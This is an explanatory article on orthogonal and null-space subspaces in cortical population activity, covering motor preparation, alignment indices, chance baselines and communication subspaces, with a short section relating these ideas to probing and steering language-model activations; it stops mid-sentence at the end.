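# Orthogonal subspaces in cortical population codes and what they teach about separating representations in AI systems

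## Population activity, null spaces and how orthogonality is measured

Orthogonal subspaces are sets of directions in the joint activity of many neurons, with each set at right angles to the others. Neuroscientists use them to explain how one group of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, can do several jobs without one disrupting another, such as planning a movement without making it or holding a memory while new sights arrive. If two signals lie along perpendicular directions, a muscle or brain area that responds to one need not respond to the other. AI language models also carry information as directions in long lists of numbers, and people who want to read or adjust one thing inside a model without affecting the rest face a similar problem.

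The idea took hold in the study of movement. When a monkey knows where it must reach but has to wait for a signal, neurons in its motor cortex become active hundreds of milliseconds before the arm moves, and many of the same neurons fire during the reach itself. Preparatory activity also occurs outside cortex. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* lists it in the cerebellum, in the superior colliculus (a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes) and even in last-order interneurons of the spinal cord. These interneurons connect directly to the cells that drive the muscles, yet the limb stays still during preparation.

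Preparatory activity may not cause movement because it is a weaker version of movement activity, below the threshold for muscle contraction. Or a gate may block it between the brain and the muscles; anatomists have traced such a gate in the brainstem for rapid eye movements. The geometrical explanation depends on how a muscle adds up its inputs, and needs neither a threshold nor a gate.

### A readout and its null space

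When electrodes record N neurons at once, researchers can count each neuron's spikes (brief electrical pulses) in a window of about 10 milliseconds. The list of these counts, or of the firing rates estimated from them, is the population activity vector, $x$. It marks one point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the point moves as the activity changes. Vyas, Golub and colleagues (2020), in *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, call this vector the neural population state. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, describe artificial networks in the same way, with the activations of a network's units in place of firing rates.

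A subspace is a line, a plane, or a flat equivalent in more dimensions that passes through the origin of this space. Because the activity of different neurons tends to rise and fall together, recorded activity usually stays close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. For a hundred neurons, Vyas and colleagues report that ten to twenty dimensions typically capture all but perhaps 5% of the variance (the spread of the activity around its average).

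A readout is whatever a muscle, or another brain area, receives from the population. The simplest model of it is a weighted sum:

$$y = Wx$$

Here $y$ is the list of outputs, and each row of the readout matrix $W$ holds one output's weights on the neurons. The row space of $W$ contains every linear combination of those rows, and the null space contains every vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$. These two subspaces are orthogonal and together span the whole space, so any activity pattern is the sum of a unique row-space part, which determines the output, and a unique null-space part, which has no effect on it. Motor researchers call directions in the row space output-potent and directions in the null space output-null. The null space usually has many dimensions. For example, with a hundred neurons and ten independent outputs, it has ninety.

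Suppose a muscle adds the firing rates of two neurons with equal weights, so that $W = (1\;\;1)$. At rates of (10, 10), the muscle receives 20. If the rates change to (14, 6), the muscle still receives 20, because the change, (4, −4), lies in the null space of $W$. If only the first neuron changes and the rates become (14, 10), the muscle receives 24. This change, (4, 0), is the sum of a potent part, (2, 2), and a null part, (2, −2), and only the potent part affects the muscle's input.

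*Constraints on neural redundancy* calls activity patterns "redundant" when they produce the same readout, as (10, 10) and (14, 6) do. In information theory, redundancy instead describes how much correlations among neurons limit a decoder's accuracy in telling stimuli apart. A population can have no redundancy in that sense, and allow perfect decoding, even when many of its activity patterns represent the same value.

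The small example also has limits that apply to large populations. Firing rates cannot fall below zero, so movement along the null line from (10, 10) has to stop at (20, 0) or (0, 20). A direction is also null only for a particular readout. The input to a second muscle with weights (1, −1) would rise from 0 to 8 as the rates went from (10, 10) to (14, 6) along the same line. Finally, the weighted sum is an approximation. Neurons have thresholds and maximum firing rates, and where several such stages lie between cortex and muscle, a direction that is null at one level of activity may not be null at another.

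### Finding the directions

Experimenters can seldom read $W$ off the brain's wiring. They estimate the relevant directions from recordings, mostly with one of two methods.

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions in which activity varies most. It starts from the covariance matrix $C$, which describes how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of $C$ are the principal components, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. The first $k$ components span the $k$-dimensional subspace that captures the most variance. Gallego, Perich and colleagues (2018), in *Cortical population activity within a preserved neural manifold underlies multiple motor behaviors*, recorded between 45 and 91 units at a time in monkey motor cortex, and twelve components captured about 73% of the variance. Because PCA uses no information about outputs, a direction with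 little variance can still drive a muscle strongly, and one with a lot of variance can be null for every muscle in the arm.

Preprocessing also affects the measured subspaces and the angles between them. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) divided each neuron's rate by its range plus a constant, so that the most active cells would not dominate, and subtracted the average over all reach directions at every moment. Because of the subtraction, their subspaces describe only how activity differs between reaches. The division changes angles. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but halving the second neuron's scale turns them into (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), which meet at about 53 degrees. The null relation still holds after this rescaling if the weights in $W$ change to match, but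 the directions are no longer perpendicular. Orthogonality therefore depends on the chosen units, and two laboratories that normalise differently can get somewhat different angles from the same cells.

The other method is regression. Regressing muscle activity on neural activity gives an estimate of $W$. An experimenter can also do the reverse and predict each neuron's firing rate from a task variable. This gives one coefficient per neuron, and together the coefficients define the direction in which population activity shifts when that variable changes. Kimmel, Elsayed and colleagues (2020) used this second approach in *Value and choice as separable and stable representations in orbitofrontal cortex*, with monkeys that could choose to hold their gaze still for several seconds to earn between zero and eight drops of juice. They estimated separate directions for the size of the offer, the animal's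 choice and the reward it could expect.

They called these representations separable, which is a weaker claim than orthogonal but often enough for a readout. Suppose one signal moves the two neurons along (1, 0) and a second moves them along (1, 1), 45 degrees away. A readout with weights (1, −1) still picks up the first signal in full and none of the second, but it is noisier. If each neuron carries independent noise of the same size, cancelling a signal at an angle $\theta$ multiplies the noise in the readout by $1/\sin\theta$, which is about 1.4 at 45 degrees, nearly 6 at 10 degrees, and less than 1.01 at 84 degrees. Clean readout therefore doesn't require an exact right angle, and most of the reduction in noise comes well before 90 degrees.

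### Comparing two subspaces

One angle describes how two lines are oriented relative to each other, but two planes or two ten-dimensional subspaces need several, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and the process ends when the smaller subspace has none left. In practice, a single calculation gives all the angles. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace, the singular values of $V_A^{\top}V_B$ are the cosines of the principal angles.

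A single number can be misleading. The floor and a wall of a room share a line, so their first principal angle is 0 degrees, but their second is 90. *Using adversarial networks to extend brain computer interface decoding accuracy over time* points out that even when two large subspaces are well aligned, their last few angles are often large. A claim of full orthogonality therefore has to rest on the smallest angle, because if that is near 90 degrees, all the others must be too. *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (2026) applies this measure to artificial networks, including the image classifier AlexNet, and compares the subspaces in which the network's activity varies with each of two quantities.

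Principal angles treat all directions within a subspace alike, however little activity there is along some of them. The alignment index weights directions by how much the population uses them. Elsayed and colleagues defined it for a preparatory period and a movement period, as the share of the preparatory variance that the main movement directions capture, relative to the most that the same number of directions could capture:

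$$A = \frac{\operatorname{Tr}\left(D_{\text{move}}^{\top}\,C_{\text{prep}}\,D_{\text{move}}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i(C_{\text{prep}})}$$

The columns of $D_{\text{move}}$ are the top $k$ principal components of movement activity (the study used ten), and $C_{\text{prep}}$ is the covariance matrix of preparatory activity. $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value of $C_{\text{prep}}$, equal to the variance along the $i$-th principal component of preparatory activity. The index is 0 when the movement components capture none of the preparatory variance and 1 when they capture as much of it as the top $k$ preparatory components do.

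Suppose preparatory activity has variances of 6, 3 and 1 along three perpendicular directions. The plane that captures the most variance captures 6 + 3 = 9. If the movement plane contains the second and third directions, it captures 3 + 1 = 4 of the preparatory variance, so the index is 4/9, or about 0.44. The index is not symmetrical, so swapping the preparatory and movement periods can change it. It is still regularly used, for example in *Multi-area activity in mouse motor cortex*, which compares the top ten components between pairs of conditions.

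In real recordings, the overlap between subspaces varies widely. Gallego and colleagues compared the activity of the same units while monkeys performed different wrist and grasping tasks, and found a great deal of overlap. The subspace from one task captured 83% as much of another task's variance as that task's own subspace did, and the three leading principal angles averaged 8.4, 11.3 and 15.1 degrees. Elsayed and colleagues found an index close to zero between preparation and movement in monkeys.

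### What chance produces

A large angle or a small index means little unless it is compared with the value expected for unrelated directions, because unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in high-dimensional spaces.

If two random vectors in $d$ dimensions have components with mean zero and variance $1/d$, each vector has a length of about one. The product of one pair of components has mean zero and variance $1/d^2$. The scalar product adds up $d$ such terms, so its variance is $1/d$ and its typical size is $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Random selection of factors preserves the correlation structure* gives the general result. In three dimensions the typical cosine is 0.58, an angle of 55 degrees. In a hundred dimensions it is 0.1, about 84 degrees, and in ten thousand it is 0.01, more than 89 degrees. This near-orthogonality also leaves room for superposition, the storage of more features than there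 are dimensions. An angle of 88 degrees between two concepts in a large network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network has separated them.

A similar rule holds for subspaces. The squared lengths of a unit vector's projections onto $d$ perpendicular axes add up to one, so if the axes point in random directions, each contributes $1/d$ on average. On average, $k$ of these axes therefore capture $k/d$ of the vector's squared length, and the same share of any evenly spread variance. *The geometry of representational drift in natural and artificial neural networks* uses this ratio as its baseline for randomly oriented subspaces. Ten random dimensions capture 0.10 of the variance in a 100-dimensional space and 0.50 in a 20-dimensional one. A measured share of 0.10 therefore equals the chance level in the first case and is a fifth of it in the second.

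For the alignment index the baseline is a little higher, because the denominator is smaller than the total variance. If a period's own top ten components hold 90% of its variance, random directions in 100 dimensions give an average index of 0.10/0.90, or 0.11. In the toy case above, a random plane in three dimensions captures on average two thirds of the total variance of 10, giving an index of 0.74. The toy case's index of 0.44 is therefore well below chance, though it looked like substantial overlap. It is the lowest value possible, since two planes in three dimensions must share a line.

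Choosing $d$ is hard because the number of recorded neurons is usually the wrong value. If the activity of a hundred neurons varies along only fifteen dimensions, two unrelated signals will overlap far more than the formula predicts for $d = 100$. To account for this, Elsayed and colleagues estimated the covariance of their data over the whole task and used it to draw 10,000 sets of random dimensions, so that directions with more variance came up more often. Their measured index was also below this baseline. This is much better evidence than an index close to zero, because it rules out the explanation that any two sets of directions in such data would look equally separate.

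Researchers who expect subspaces to be similar have to test whether the angles between them are unusually small, rather than unusually large. Gallego and colleagues did this by comparing the real angles with those from surrogate data that kept the original covariance over time and across targets but not across neurons. The recorded angles were 8.4, 11.3 and 15.1 degrees, below the surrogate thresholds of 31.0, 38.9 and 44.6 degrees.

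Noise can also make correlated directions look orthogonal. If half the variance in each of two sets of regression coefficients is noise, two identical directions will show a correlation of about 0.5, and noisier data will bring it closer to zero. In that case, a non-significant correlation is a sign of too few trials. Kimmel and colleagues noticed that the usual test is designed to avoid mistaking orthogonal representations for correlated ones, when the error they needed to avoid was the reverse. They therefore compared their correlations with those that perfectly correlated directions would show given the measured amount of noise. Theirs were significantly closer to zero, which establishes that the directions differ but not that they are perpendicular.

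Researchers can also compare subspaces by testing prediction instead of measuring an angle. Fermino de Oliveira, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep reveals dynamics integrating and segregating movement and stimulus representations in V1*, recorded from the visual cortex of mice and evoked a signal there by stimulating other parts of cortex with light. Using only activity within that signal's subspace, they could predict an animal's running speed better than from random subspaces of the same size, so the running and light-evoked signals shared dimensions. But a decoder trained directly on the light-evoked signal failed to predict running speed, which shows that two signals can occupy the same subspace and still point in different directions within it.

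### What orthogonality leaves open

Orthogonality is a geometrical relation between directions. Each further claim needs its own evidence, whether that the variables involved are statistically independent, that different neurons carry them, or that changing one has no effect on the other, though people often infer all three from orthogonality. *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* calls the geometrical property encoding vector orthogonality and treats it as one of several definitions of neural independence.

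Two variables are statistically independent if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. Activity in orthogonal subspaces can still be dependent. In motor cortex the preparatory and movement subspaces are orthogonal, but Elsayed and colleagues could predict a monkey's activity in the movement subspace from its earlier activity in the preparatory one, with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.95 in one animal and 0.97 in the other. Independent variables can also be encoded along directions that aren't orthogonal. For example, an experimenter could choose the direction and speed of each reach independently at random, and the neurons could still encode them along directions 45 degrees apart.

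Tang, Herikstad and colleagues (2020), in *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation*, used statistical dependence as the criterion for separating subspaces and did not require them to be orthogonal. The monkeys remembered a location and later looked towards it, so the memory and the movement plan always concerned the same target. The researchers searched for the way of unmixing activity from two delay periods that minimised the mutual information between the resulting patterns, reducing it from 0.33 to 0.08 bits. Results about dependence and results about angles are often grouped together as "independent subspaces", but they are not interchangeable.

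Signals carried by separate groups of neurons are always orthogonal. For example, a signal that uses only the first of two neurons has direction (1, 0), and one that uses only the second has direction (0, 1). But (1, 1) and (1, −1) are also orthogonal, and both neurons contribute to each. Cortex seems to favour this shared arrangement. Ames and Churchland (2019), in *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons*, recorded 1,150 units in two monkeys that turned a pedal with one arm at a time. They scored each unit from −1 to 1, where 1 means active only for the arm on the opposite side of the body, which that half of the brain mainly controls, and 0 means equally active for both. The median scores in the two monkeys were 0.07 and 0.31 for neurons, compared with 0.86 and 0.98 for muscles, which were scored by the arm they belong to. The activity for each arm still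 occupied its own subspace, but removing neurons to silence one arm's signals would also damage the other's.

Causal independence matters most for control, but passive recording cannot establish it. Neurons in a circuit influence one another, so activity along a null direction can become activity along a potent direction a moment later. In the earlier example of two neurons and a muscle, suppose the neurons' connections turn half of any displacement along (1, −1) into displacement along (1, 1) at the next time step. Pushing the rates from (10, 10) to (14, 6) leaves the muscle's input at 20 at first, but one step later the rates are (14, 10) and the input is 24.

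Elsayed and colleagues built a simple model of motor cortex on this principle, in which a go signal switches on a connection from the preparatory subspace to the movement subspace. The subspaces are orthogonal by construction, but the preparatory state still determines the size and timing of the movement activity that follows. To test whether two directions are isolated from each other, researchers have to perturb activity along one and measure the effect on the other over time.

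### The same geometry in a language model

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of activations, called the residual stream, at each token's position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in, so the vector serves as the model's population activity vector. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into a score for each possible next token. The unembedding is a readout matrix like $W$ above, but anyone with the model's weights can look up its entries, whereas a neuroscientist has to estimate a brain's readout matrix.

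Researchers study the directions in between with probes and steering. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained to read a variable from the activations, such as whether a statement is true. In steering, researchers add, remove or replace a component of the activations along some direction and observe how the model's output changes. A successful probe shows that the variable can be read from the activations, but only an intervention such as steering shows whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

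## How motor cortex prepares a movement without causing it

For decades, researchers usually explained preparatory activity as a weaker copy of the activity that drives the movement. Suppose a reach to the left raises the firing rates of two neurons by 10 and 4, and preparing the reach raises them by 3 and 1.2. If a muscle's input is the sum of the two rates, that input rises by 14 during the reach but only 4.2 during preparation. If the muscle's threshold lies between those values, the arm stays still during preparation.

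If preparatory activity were a weaker copy of movement activity, it should have the same tuning, meaning that each neuron's firing should depend on reach direction in the same way. In the motor cortex of monkeys, tuning often changes between preparation and movement. A neuron may fire most when the animal prepares to reach left but most during reaches to the right, and scaling one pattern cannot produce the other. The near-zero overlap that Elsayed and colleagues measured shows that this objection also applies to the population as a whole.

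A change of tuning keeps the arm still only if the new pattern lies in the muscle's null space. If preparation raised the two rates by (4, 10), the pattern would be new but the muscle would again receive 14. To explain the stillness, researchers therefore need to estimate the muscle's weights as well as the neurons' tuning.

A gate would keep preparatory activity from causing movement whatever the pattern of that activity. Omnipause neurons in the brainstem act as a gate for saccades, which are rapid jumps of the eyes, by inhibiting the circuits that generate them. Activity can build up in the frontal eye fields, a part of frontal cortex that helps direct gaze, until the combined signal from there and the superior colliculus makes the omnipause neurons stop firing. The blink reflex also inhibits omnipause neurons, and preparatory activity in the superior colliculus can then affect the eyes,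 which suggests that the gate had been blocking a signal that could already move them.

For the arm, the equivalent might be a class of inhibitory neurons in motor cortex that blocks its output during the wait. *The roles of monkey M1 neuron classes in movement preparation and execution* reports no such class in recordings from primary motor cortex (M1). Such a class could still exist, because the cells might be too rare or too small for electrodes to pick up, or a different small group might block output in each task. But inhibitory neurons in cortex could not block all of the output, since preparatory activity also reaches interneurons in the spinal cord.

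### The output-null hypothesis

*Cortical activity in the null space* (Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues, 2014) proposed that the arm can stay still during preparation without a gate that blocks cortical output. Synapses do not change radically within milliseconds, so cortical activity presumably drives the muscles through much the same weights before and during a reach. According to the output-null hypothesis, preparatory activity changes mainly along directions in which its weighted effects on the muscles cancel out.

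They trained two monkeys to look at a central point while a target was visible, wait for a signal, and then reach along a straight or curved path. They recorded neurons in M1 and in dorsal premotor cortex, a neighbouring area involved in planning, along with the electrical activity of the arm muscles. After reducing the neural data to six dimensions and the muscle data to three, they estimated the readout matrix $W$ by regression, which gave three output-potent dimensions and three output-null ones. They then projected the preparatory activity onto each set and measured how strongly it differed between reaches.

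They fitted $W$ only to data from the movement period. Muscle activity hardly changes during preparation, so including the delay in the regression would have favoured weights that cancel preparatory activity. The result would then have been partly a product of the fitting procedure.

Preparatory tuning was between 2.8 and 8.2 times stronger in the null dimensions than in the potent ones, with a geometric mean of 4.5. If preparatory activity were spread evenly over all six dimensions, the ratio would be about 1. If strength here means variance, a ratio of 4.5 leaves about 18% of the tuning in the potent dimensions, and a ratio of 2.8 leaves about 26%. Most of the activity cancels, and a threshold in the spinal cord or the muscles could absorb the rest. The hypothesis therefore reduces the need for a threshold but doesn't rule one out.

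Averaging over many trials could make activity look null even if it strayed into potent directions on every trial, because deviations in opposite directions would cancel. On single trials, the ratios were lower, at 2.1 and 2.7, but tuning was still stronger in the null dimensions. Some decrease is expected, because random variation in spike counts should not favour null directions and so pulls the ratio towards 1.

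Kaufman and colleagues also treated premotor cortex as the source and M1 as the receiving area. They found that cancellation largely explained why preparatory activity is weaker in M1 than in premotor cortex. M1 is still active during preparation because part of the premotor activity affects it, while the rest has little effect.

### Communication subspaces

The same reasoning can apply wherever one brain area receives input from another. *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace* (Semedo, Zandvakili and colleagues, 2019) tested it in the first two areas of visual cortex, V1 and V2. The researchers recorded from both areas at once in anaesthetised monkeys and used fluctuations in V1 activity to predict those in V2.

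Their method, reduced-rank regression, fits $y = Wx$ but limits the rank of $W$, which is the number of independent directions in $x$ that can affect the prediction. The researchers tested how high the rank had to be before the predictions stopped improving. For comparison, they also predicted the activity of a separate, matched group of V1 neurons.

Predicting V2 activity from V1 activity required fewer dimensions than predicting the activity of other V1 neurons. The V1 directions that mattered for V2 are called a communication subspace. They did not match the directions along which V1 activity varied most, so V1 activity could change a lot with little corresponding change in V2. A V1 direction that seems not to affect the recorded V2 neurons may still affect unrecorded ones.

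MacDowell, Buschman and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplexed subspaces route neural activity across brain-wide networks*, extended the idea from one pair of areas to much of the mouse brain. They combined imaging of the cortical surface with electrode recordings from eight regions. Different directions of activity within a region correlated with activity in different networks of other regions. When a region's activity aligned with one of these directions, activity rose in the matching network. This would let a region change which others it influences by changing its pattern of activity, without changing its connections. But these links are correlations, which a third region driving both sides could also produce.

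*Brain-wide dynamics linking sensation to action during decision-making* also applied the motor version of the test beyond motor cortex, dividing activity in regions across the mouse brain into movement and movement-null dimensions. The movement dimensions were those that best matched activity in the brainstem nuclei that drive licking, which served as the output in place of muscle recordings.

### Gaze, attention and the meaning of the weights

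Researchers now use Kaufman and colleagues' result as evidence in other debates, though its original interpretation is less settled than their citations suggest. *The equilibrium point hypothesis revisited*, for instance, cites it against the theory that the nervous system moves a limb by shifting the posture at which muscle forces balance.

Lebedev (2017), in a commentary also titled *Cortical activity in the null space*, noted that an older method using the same kind of weighted sum had led to a different conclusion. In the 1980s, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues represented each motor cortex neuron by an arrow, scaled the arrows by the neurons' firing rates and added them up. The total, called the population vector, is a readout with one output for each dimension of physical space. In a very similar delayed task, it already pointed towards the coming movement while the monkey waited,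 so some of the delay activity must have been potent for that readout.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A population vector can shrink to a fifth of its length and still point the same way, and Lebedev acknowledged that nobody had established how large the potent part was. The findings also rely on different readouts, one of direction in space and the other of muscle activity. Lebedev suggested running the null-space analysis on the older data, which would settle the question directly.

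The tasks also differed in where the monkeys could look. Kaufman and colleagues' monkeys had to keep their eyes on the centre during the delay and could look elsewhere once the reach began, whereas Georgopoulos's could look at the target throughout. Gaze direction affects neurons in both M1 and premotor cortex, and premotor neurons also respond to where an animal is attending. Lebedev therefore proposed that the null dimensions might contain signals about gaze and attention instead of a mechanism for holding back the arm. The older results could equally be misleading, if the population vector was following the eyes. Requiring the monkeys to fixate during both the delay and the reach would help to separate these possibilities.

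If Lebedev is right about gaze, the preparatory activity still cancels at the muscles, but the explanation for why it is there changes. *Conservation of preparatory neural events in monkey motor cortex* compares reaches made after a cue, reaches that monkeys started by themselves, and fast, nearly automatic reaches. The same preparatory patterns appeared in all three, even when they led the movement activity by only a few tens of milliseconds. Before self-initiated reaches, preparatory activity grew until it was strongest just before the arm moved, when activity that held the arm back should have been falling. This activity is therefore unlikely to exist only to enforce a wait. The results are weaker evidence against a contribution from gaze, because animals tend to look where they are about to reach.

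Lebedev also objected to $W$ itself. Regression weights describe which signals rise and fall together, and they need not match the connections between cortex and muscle. M1 neurons can correlate with arm muscles even when researchers find no sign of a fast connection between them, perhaps because both receive a common input. Decoders trained on one behaviour also tend to fail on very different ones; one fitted to forward walking typically does not work for backward walking. Because $W$ was fitted to movement, it may not be meaningful when applied to preparation.

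However, a decoder that had failed would not necessarily give a small output. It could just as easily predict large movements in the wrong direction. Decoder failure also does not explain why the null dimensions contained the stronger signal, which Lebedev found more surprising. The objection still limits what the experiment establishes about wiring. Tests with brain-machine interfaces avoid that problem because the experimenter sets the weights.

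### Preparing to follow a moving target

Smooth pursuit is the slow eye movement that keeps a moving object in view. In one part of the frontal eye fields, neurons become steadily more active for hundreds of milliseconds before a target moves, while the eyes are still. They fire again when pursuit begins. *Mechanisms that allow cortical preparatory activity without inappropriate movement* applied a version of Kaufman and colleagues' test to 146 of these neurons in two monkeys.

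The researchers fitted a readout to eye velocity while targets moved in eight directions, and checked that it worked in a separate block of trials. They then applied it to the period before trials in which the target always moved the same way, which let the animal prepare. Although the eyes were not moving during this period, the readout predicted movement in the expected direction, averaging 2.9 degrees per second on simulated single trials.

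The main directions of preparatory and pursuit activity were about 65 degrees apart, so activity along the preparatory direction has a component 0.42 times as large along the pursuit direction (cos 65° = 0.42). This partial overlap came from two groups of neurons. In the larger group, firing changed in similar ways during preparation and pursuit, and the two directions were only 26 degrees apart. In the smaller group, firing tended to change in opposite ways, so the directions were 151 degrees apart. The readout from the larger group predicted eye movement during preparation, while the readout from the smaller group predicted no significant movement.

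The study's alternative explanation is that this area controls gain, meaning how strongly a moving image drives the eyes. In simplified form:

$$v = g(x)\,m$$

Here $v$ is eye velocity, $m$ is the motion of the image and $g(x)$ is the gain, which multiplies $m$ and depends on cortical activity. While the target is still, $m$ is zero, so $v$ is zero whatever the gain. Preparatory activity can therefore lie along a potent direction without moving the eyes.

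The researchers measured the gain by moving the target at 5 degrees per second for 50 milliseconds while the monkeys waited. The same movement produced a larger eye response later in the wait, when neurons in the area were more active. The response was also larger when the monkeys expected fast targets, averaging 3.0 degrees per second compared with 2.3 when they expected slow ones. Responses were largest in the expected direction but grew during the wait in every direction.

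These measurements support the gain account, but they came from sessions without neural recording, so the link to neural activity is inferred from parallel changes in behaviour and firing. Two other findings are hard to reconcile with a simple multiplication of gain and visual motion. Electrical stimulation of the area can produce smooth eye movements on its own, and monkeys and humans can sometimes begin pursuit before anything moves. The researchers attributed the first finding to stimulation driving connected brainstem neurons artificially.

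The pursuit result shows that not every motor area prepares in a null space, but it does not overturn the arm result. The researchers suggested why the two systems might differ. Some cells in motor cortex connect, directly or through a single intermediate cell, to the spinal neurons that drive arm muscles, which leaves few other places to stop an unwanted command. In pursuit, the signal from the frontal eye fields meets visual motion signals further downstream. The researchers expected different systems to use different combinations of gates, gain control and cancellation.

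### Signals to and from the limb

The brain can send out motor signals even while a muscle's force stays constant. Muscles contain spindles, which are sensors that respond to stretch. A separate set of motor neurons, called gamma motor neurons, adjusts the spindles' sensitivity without directly changing the muscle's force. In *Goal-dependent tuning of muscle spindle receptors during movement preparation*, Papaioannou and Dimitriou (2021) recorded from the nerve fibres of spindles in people who were waiting to move a cursor with the wrist.

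Primary spindle fibres fired less during the wait when the coming movement would stretch their muscle, starting about 80 milliseconds after the target appeared. The recordings showed no such decrease when the movement would shorten the muscle, and no matching change in muscle activity or hand position. They came from only eight fibres in six people, but experiments with a robotic handle supported the finding. When the robot unexpectedly pushed the arm, stretch reflexes in shoulder muscles were weaker if participants were preparing a movement that would stretch those muscles. In the fastest, spinal part of the reflex, this effect depended on the load and disappeared when the muscle was already working hard.

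Papaioannou and Dimitriou did not test the output-null hypothesis or trace the signal to its source in the brain. If preparatory activity in cortex contributes to this tuning, though, some of it must affect the gamma motor neurons while cancelling out at the neurons that produce force. In the notation used earlier, the readout matrix would need extra rows for the spindles. The null space would then be smaller, and some of the activity that looks like planning without output would be output that muscle recordings don't detect.

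Motor cortex also receives signals from the limb. Voigt, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *Somatosensory input drives membrane potential dynamics in motor cortex*, asked whether some of the activity before a movement comes from these signals. They trained mice to reach for a sensor, cut the sensory nerves from the forelimb in some of them, and recorded the voltage inside 22 motor cortex neurons in each group. Just before movement, the average voltage changed by 2.0 millivolts in intact mice and 0.6 millivolts in mice with cut nerves. The change also began later in mice with cut nerves, 0.15 seconds before movement instead of 0.45.

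Voigt and colleagues suggested that muscles become slightly active before the limb visibly moves, and that sensory signals from them reach the cortex. They presented this as compatible with the null-space account, and a signal from the limb could indeed arrive along directions that are null for the muscles. But it would be harder to call that signal preparation if it were partly a consequence of a movement that had already begun.

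The result may not carry over to monkeys waiting for a cue. The mice moved whenever they chose, so the experiment had no instructed waiting period. Earlier studies also found that cutting sensory nerves in monkeys did not change the timing of preparatory firing. The surgery may have altered the mice in other ways, since most recordings took place the day after it and the control animals had no sham operation. Some neurons in the mice with cut nerves still fired before movement, which suggests that at least part of the activity has another source.

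### Keeping activity in the null space

*Motor Networks*, a 2024 commentary by Churchland, treated preparation as one case of a broader phenomenon. If a network has many output-null dimensions and its current activity strongly shapes its later activity, an input can change the network's state immediately and its output later. Motor cortex might use this when correcting a reach, cancelling one or joining several together. This broader account explains why null activity would appear outside instructed delays, but it is harder to refute, since almost any activity with no immediate effect on the muscles could count as an example. It becomes testable when it predicts which later movement a particular null state will produce.

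Neural activity does not automatically stay within a null space. *Optimal anticipatory control as a theory of motor preparation* modelled motor cortex connected to the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with cortex. The model had to bring cortical activity quickly to a state from which the right movement would follow. These target states lay in the null space, but the activity briefly left that space on the way to them, enough to make the simulated hand drift.

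When the modellers penalised early movement, the networks prepared quickly without the drift. These networks relied on feedback that adjusted the input based on the cortex's current state. A simple feedforward input, which lacks this correction, could not limit the growth of activity that would move the arm.

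## Separate but linked subspaces for preparation and movement

Kaufman and colleagues interpreted their null-space result to mean that the arm stays still as long as preparatory activity avoids the few directions that drive the muscles. On this interpretation, preparatory activity could share all its other directions with activity during the reach.

Elsayed and colleagues compared this overlapping arrangement with two others. In an independent arrangement, preparation and movement use orthogonal subspaces, and activity in one is unrelated to activity in the other. Earlier recordings had suggested a similar independence between holding a posture and making a movement, because neurons' responses changed seemingly at random between the two. In an orthogonal-but-linked arrangement, the subspaces are still orthogonal, but the preparatory pattern is consistently related to the movement pattern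 that follows.

A null-space test cannot distinguish overlapping subspaces from orthogonal ones. Suppose activity during a reach varies along two perpendicular directions, b and c, and the muscle responds only to b. Preparatory activity along either c or a third direction, a, perpendicular to both, would leave the muscle still. The alignment index would be 1 for activity along c, because the movement plane contains all of the preparatory variance, but 0 for activity along a.

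Full orthogonality is therefore a stronger claim than avoiding the potent directions. It would also help a monkey prepare one reach while making another. Churchland noted that when a monkey makes two reaches in quick succession, each has its own preparatory phase. If the monkey prepared the second reach along c while still making the first, the two signals would mix and the first reach might change course. Preparing along a would avoid this, as long as no activity passed from a into b or c.

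Elsayed and colleagues argued that orthogonality to the whole movement subspace implies the null-space result, which is true if the muscle's weights lie within the movement subspace. But a muscle that weighted a and b equally would respond to a during preparation and to b during the reach. A low index therefore can't replace an estimate of the muscle's weights.

### Different directions in the same neurons

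Elsayed and colleagues trained two monkeys to touch the centre of a screen, wait after a target appeared in one of eight positions around it, and reach for the target when cued. They recorded 127 neurons in one animal and 98 in the other, from M1 and the neighbouring premotor cortex. They measured how similarly each pair of neurons responded during preparation, and again during movement. The similarities during preparation explained little of the variation in the similarities during movement, with an $R^2$ of 0.11 in one monkey and 0.09 in the other. Two neurons that responded similarly during preparation often responded differently during movement, a few hundred milliseconds later.

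Both this change and the near-zero alignment index could have arisen because some neurons were active only during preparation and others only during movement. To test this, the researchers scored each neuron by how strongly it preferred one period over the other. The scores clustered around zero, with no sign of two groups. The similarities also changed just as much among neurons that were strongly tuned to reach direction in both periods.

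The separation also did not follow from a null-space mechanism alone. The researchers calculated the alignment index for four existing models of motor cortex, three of which kept preparatory activity out of the output directions. All four showed much more overlap than the monkey recordings because their preparatory directions lay partly or wholly inside the movement subspace.

The evidence for a link was that a linear formula predicted movement activity almost perfectly from preparatory activity, using averages over trials for each reach direction. If both patterns vary smoothly with the target's direction, such a formula will predict one from the other even if information about the target reaches each subspace separately. The prediction therefore shows that the two patterns are consistently related, but not that activity passes from one subspace to the other. Stronger evidence would come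 from variation between trials, or from an experiment that triggers the transfer.

### How the transfer could work

The recordings suggest a sequence. In the first 150 milliseconds after a target appears, the patterns for different targets spread apart in the preparatory subspace, while activity in the movement subspace hardly changes. After the go cue, the preparatory patterns converge and the movement patterns spread apart. Once the arm is moving, activity in the movement subspace rotates along curved paths that start at different points for different reaches.

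Elsayed and colleagues' model reproduces this sequence. In simplified form:

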